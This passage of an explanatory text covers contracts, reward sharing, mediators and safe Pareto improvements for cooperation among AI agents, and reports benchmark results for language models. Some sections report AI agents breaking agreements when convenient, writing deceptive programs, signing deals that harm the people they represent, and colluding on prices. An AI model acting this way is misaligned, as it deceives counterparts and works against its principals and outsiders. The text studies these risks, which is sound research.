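The contract changes only the rewards and doesn't force anyone to act a certain way. For example, Alice might propose that whoever keeps their own colour pays the other 2 points. If Bob paints yellow, Alice then gets 2 with red and $3 - 2 = 1$ with blue. If he paints green, she also gets 2 with red and 1 with blue after the payments. Repainting is now the dominant strategy for both of them.

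The main theorem says that if all the agents can observe the state and the permitted contracts are rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the extended game produces the largest possible total reward. The reason is easiest to see from the proposer's side. A single refusal cancels the whole contract, so agent $j$ accepts if it gets at least $v_j$, its payoff without a contract. The proposer can keep the rest,

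$$W - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j,$$

where $W$ is the total reward under the contract. The proposer can't change the payoffs $v_j$, as the burglar-alarm company could, so it does best by making $W$ as large as possible.

Richness means that the permitted contracts include transfers large and specific enough to support the best joint plan. If no transfer could exceed half a point, Alice would still gain by painting blue. Detectability means that the transfers can depend on who has departed from the plan. Suppose a contract can depend only on whether both houses have been repainted, and Alice must pay Bob $t$ points if they haven't. Keeping blue brings her 1 extra point, so deterring her requires $t \geq 1$. But Bob receives $t$ if he keeps green, so deterring him requires $t \leq -1$. No transfer between them can deter both. A fine paid to an outsider could, but then the transfers would no longer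 add up to zero.

The theorem is about the total payoff, and the proposer can take almost all of the gain. If Alice proposes, she can add a clause that Bob pays her 0.99 when both houses are repainted, which leaves him with 1.01 instead of 1 and her with 2.99. Tossing a coin to decide who proposes would give each neighbour about 2 on average, but the loser of the toss would still gain almost nothing.

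The claim that *every* equilibrium is efficient can also fail when more than one agent must accept a contract. If only Bob has to answer Alice's proposal, his answer decides whether it takes effect, so he has no reason to refuse a contract that would make him better off. But if Bob and Carol answer at the same time and each expects the other to refuse, neither can change the outcome by accepting, so refusing every contract is an equilibrium. The theorem holds only if the agents answer in turn or are assumed to accept an offer that would help them if it took effect.

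The experiments covered simple one-move games and small simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. With contracts available, the learning programs found policies close to the best for the group, though the designers chose which contracts the programs could write. The theorem doesn't account for the fact that a program must try many contracts before it learns which ones are worth signing. An extended version by Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani (2024), *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, adds a training method for this problem. A larger set of contracts permits better outcomes but takes longer to explore.

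### The smallest share that works

A contract that sets a payment for every state and action can be long. Agents can instead share a fixed proportion of whatever they earn, and Willis and colleagues calculate the smallest share that is enough for cooperation. In their main example, a player who defects gets 1 point, and a player who cooperates gives the other player 3.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
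|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each keeps a proportion $s$ of its reward and gives the rest to the other. Cooperating costs a player $s$, because it keeps only that part of the point it gives up. It also raises the other player's reward by 3, of which $3(1-s)$ comes back. Cooperation is therefore dominant if

$$3(1-s) > s, \quad \text{or} \quad s < \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

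So each must give away slightly more than a quarter. Willis and colleagues treat the limit, 3/4 here, as a measure of how far individual and group interests diverge in a game. A high limit means that a little sharing is enough to align those interests.

Sharing scores has the same effect as benevolence. In the painting game, an agent can keep at most two thirds of its own score for this to work. If it keeps two thirds and receives a third of the other agent's score, it gives the other's score half the weight of its own, which is the threshold at which benevolent neighbours repaint. A designer could build that weight into the agents' goals, or selfish agents could agree to it by contract.

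With three players, how much each must give away depends on who benefits from whose cooperation and who can share with whom. If the 3 points from cooperating are split equally between the other two players, each player has to give away two fifths of its reward. If instead player 1's cooperation helps only player 2, player 2's helps only player 3, and player 3's helps only player 1, the figure is still two fifths when each player must share equally with both others. But if each player can share only with the player who helps it, a quarter is enough again.

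Large groups can need far more sharing. On the street where each resident got 1 point from their own favourite colour and 0.1 points from every other repainted house, suppose each of 100 residents divides the shared part of their score equally among the other 99. Repainting costs a resident $s$ and brings the others $99 \times 0.1 = 9.9$ points in total. The resident gets back a fraction $(1-s)/99$ of that, so repainting is dominant if

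$$9.9 \times \frac{1-s}{99} > s, \quad \text{or} \quad s < \tfrac{1}{11}.$$

Each resident therefore has to give away more than 90% of their score.

A contract that makes both agents share the same fraction of their rewards can also lead a better-off agent to refuse it. If player 1 in the table gets an extra 9 points whatever happens, its incentives are unchanged, so sharing about a quarter still makes cooperation dominant. But player 1 gets 10 without the contract, when both defect, and only $\tfrac{3}{4} \times 12 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 3 = 9.75$ with it, when both cooperate, so it refuses to sign. Excluding those 9 points from sharing would solve this.

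### Language models that can sign contracts

Programs trained for one game are hard to compare across remedies, but a language model can read the rules of any remedy. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without extended reasoning. It instructed every model to maximise its own points, and replaced the action names with neutral labels to make the models less likely to recognise a famous game.

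The models played four games. One is a prisoner's dilemma with the same scores as the painting game, and another is a public goods game with three players. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides whether to share the returns.

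Without any remedy, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used extended reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time except in the public good game, and usually did worst as a result.

The contract procedure gave the models a part in writing the terms:

1. Each model proposes a list of payments that depend on the players' actions.
2. The models vote for as many proposals as they like. The one with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties.
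3. Each model accepts or rejects the winning contract.
4. The models play, and the system makes any agreed payments automatically.

The mediator procedure was similar, but the models proposed a rule for a third party that would act for anyone who delegated to it. In the painting game, a good rule would have the mediator act as the flexible lawyer did, switching colours if both neighbours delegate and keeping the delegating neighbour's colour if only one does.

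Tewolde and colleagues compared these procedures with repeated play, either against the same partner or against changing partners whose past behaviour the models could see. The table shows payoffs averaged over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows a simulation in which models that score better become more common over 1,000 steps.

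| Remedy | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners' partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts raised the models' average score from 1.10 to 1.84, where full cooperation is worth 2. In the trust game, repetition worked better than contracts, with the models averaging 9.3 out of 10 with repetition and 8.7 with contracts.

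In the simulation, selection removed the more cooperative models when there was no remedy, but with contracts, mediators or repetition it removed the models that handled the remedy badly. This is an encouraging sign that training might not undo cooperation when a remedy is in place. However, the simulation only changed how common six fixed models were. It didn't train new models, which might have learned to exploit the contracts.

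When the models explained why they cooperated, they mostly cited their own payoff. That fits the theory, since a good contract makes cooperation profitable for a selfish agent. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these remedies except the simpler reputation system can support any outcome that everyone prefers to an equilibrium of the original game, if repeated encounters are likely enough to continue. They also point out that it remains an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect. Their procedure requires every player to accept, so even with two players, one player's acceptance can't bring the contract into force if the other rejects it.

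### Bad proposals and unequal deals

The models rarely deadlocked by rejecting each other's proposals. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's vote between 70% and 90% of the time, and the players accepted the winning contract even more often. One well-designed proposal was usually enough, so a weak negotiator could benefit from a partner's better draft.

Drafting contracts was harder in some games than in others. The proposed contracts made cooperation a weakly dominant strategy (never worse than defecting and sometimes better) 94% of the time in the public good game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, every model except Claude succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time. The payments there have to be larger and less symmetrical because the second player can gain 10 points by keeping the returns, while each player in the prisoner's dilemma gains only 1 by defecting.

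GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator even when doing so would have raised their payoff. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best action but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Contracts also confused both models in the stag hunt, where agents need only trust each other, and were the only remedy that didn't solve that game for them. This suggests that a complicated remedy can hinder agents when a simple one would work.

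Some of the deals were unequal, which the group averages don't show. In the public good game with contracts, the group earned 1.44 per player, close to the maximum of 1.50. But Claude averaged only 0.85, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. The group lost too little to free-riding to explain this gap, so payments probably account for much of it. Claude's results varied widely over the three repetitions, so its exact average means little. Still, an agent that signs too readily can end up worse off than with no contract, even when the total is close to the maximum.

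### Writing and keeping an agreement

In those experiments the system carried out every payment, so nobody could break a contract. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) examines agents that negotiate agreements in ordinary language and then choose whether to perform them. The agreements extend over time, can depend on later events and don't cover everything that might happen.

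The language models negotiated contracts worth less than those reached by a simple rule for making concessions. They also left out clauses for foreseeable events, although the ability to include such clauses is one of the main advantages of writing contracts in ordinary language. They often broke their contracts when it was convenient, even though keeping them would have secured the gains from trade.

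The models became more reliable when they were told not to break contracts or given incentives based on repeated dealings, but both measures often substantially reduced the value they obtained. The results differ from CoopEval's because agents there chose among small tables of payments, which is a well-defined problem, and automatic payment removed the temptation to cheat. The agents here had neither advantage, since they had to foresee events and keep their word.

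An outsider can enforce an agreement only if it knows what the agents agreed. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) therefore compares several ways of writing agreements down, from ordinary language to computer code. Code is easier to enforce because the system can run it to work out who owes what. Ordinary language can cover exceptions that nobody knows how to program, but somebody has to interpret it. If Alice's contract with Bob says "red" and her agent chooses a dark pink, code that checks a colour number gives a definite answer, but that answer may not match what Bob meant by "red".

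Agents can also write short programs for each other to read. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models submitted such programs in place of actions, and both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged. Readable code therefore doesn't ensure cooperation, because an agent can write a program that misleads its readers. A readable program also doesn't bind a language model that can still act outside it.

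### Changing the agents' instructions

Principals who don't know how their agents will bargain, and can't agree on who should get what, may still be able to make the bargaining less damaging. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes to the agents' instructions that leave no principal worse off, however the agents would have played under the original instructions.

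One of their examples, slightly simplified, is a dispute over territory. Each side sends an agent, armed or unarmed, who can demand the territory or hold back. An armed agent who meets an unarmed one gets 5 for its side and leaves the other with −5, so neither side wants to disarm alone. If both agents are armed and both demand the territory, they fight.

| What the agents do | Both armed | Both unarmed |
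|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only agent 1 demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only agent 2 demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both hold back | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The principals now jointly instruct their agents to go unarmed but to choose between demanding and holding back *as if the payoffs were those of the armed dispute*. If the agents would have fought, each side now gets 1 instead of −5. Otherwise, each side gets what it would have got before. Neither principal has to estimate how likely a fight was. If the chance was 20%, each gains $0.2 \times 6 = 1.2$ on average, and if it was zero, neither loses anything.

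The pretence is essential. If the unarmed agents responded to the real payoffs, demanding would be the dominant strategy, because it gives 1 instead of 0 against an agent who demands and 2 instead of 1 against an agent who holds back. Both would demand, and each side would get 1. That outcome is efficient, but it isn't safe, because a principal whose agent would have won 2 in the armed dispute would be worse off.

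The result assumes that agents never choose a strictly dominated action and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions. A program that receives its payoffs as input might satisfy the second assumption quite well, but a language model that reads a description of the game might not, since the word "unarmed" could itself make it bolder. Each principal also has to be sure that the other has changed its agent's instructions, and readable code or conditional commitments help with this.

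In the painting game, an instruction to switch both houses is a safe improvement, because selfish agents would certainly have chosen blue and green, and it amounts to an ordinary contract between the principals. Safe improvements add more in disputes where the outcome is uncertain. But they don't always lead to an efficient outcome, and the principals may disagree about which of several to adopt. Finding one can also be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, under certain assumptions about how the agents play, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

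### Whose payoff counts?

A contract can be efficient for the agents and bad for the people they represent. Suppose Alice and Bob each value keeping their own colour at 2 and the other's switching at 1. Each gets 2 if they keep blue and green but only 1 if they both switch to red and yellow, so they have no reason to trade. But if their agents were trained to close deals and score a point for each signature, both agents gain by signing a contract for red and yellow. Refusing would be inefficient by the agents' scores, even though the contract makes both Alice and Bob worse off.

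Payments can likewise fail to reach the people the agents act for. In the original painting game, Alice's agent might transfer 1.5 points of reward to Bob's agent for painting Bob's house yellow. This compensates the agent for the point it loses, but Bob gets nothing in return for having a yellow house. A side payment makes the deal better for both neighbours only if it reaches Bob or buys something he wants. This problem didn't arise in the learning experiments, because the agents' rewards were the only payoffs in the model.

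An agent can harm the other side by doing exactly what its principal wants. After the contract is signed, Alice gains a point if her agent breaks it without a penalty. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* warns that principals and their agents may both encourage breaches for extra profit. Before signing, however, Alice wants Bob to believe that her agent will keep its promises, because otherwise he may refuse the deal. To reassure him, she could give up her power to change the agent's instructions after signing, if Bob can check that she has done so.

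Cooperation between agents can also harm outsiders, as when sellers' agents agree to keep prices high. Tewolde and colleagues name collusion as a risk of their own work. To protect herself, Alice could require her agent to get her approval for any contract about her house. The agent would negotiate and she could refuse, but she would have to read every contract before it took effect.
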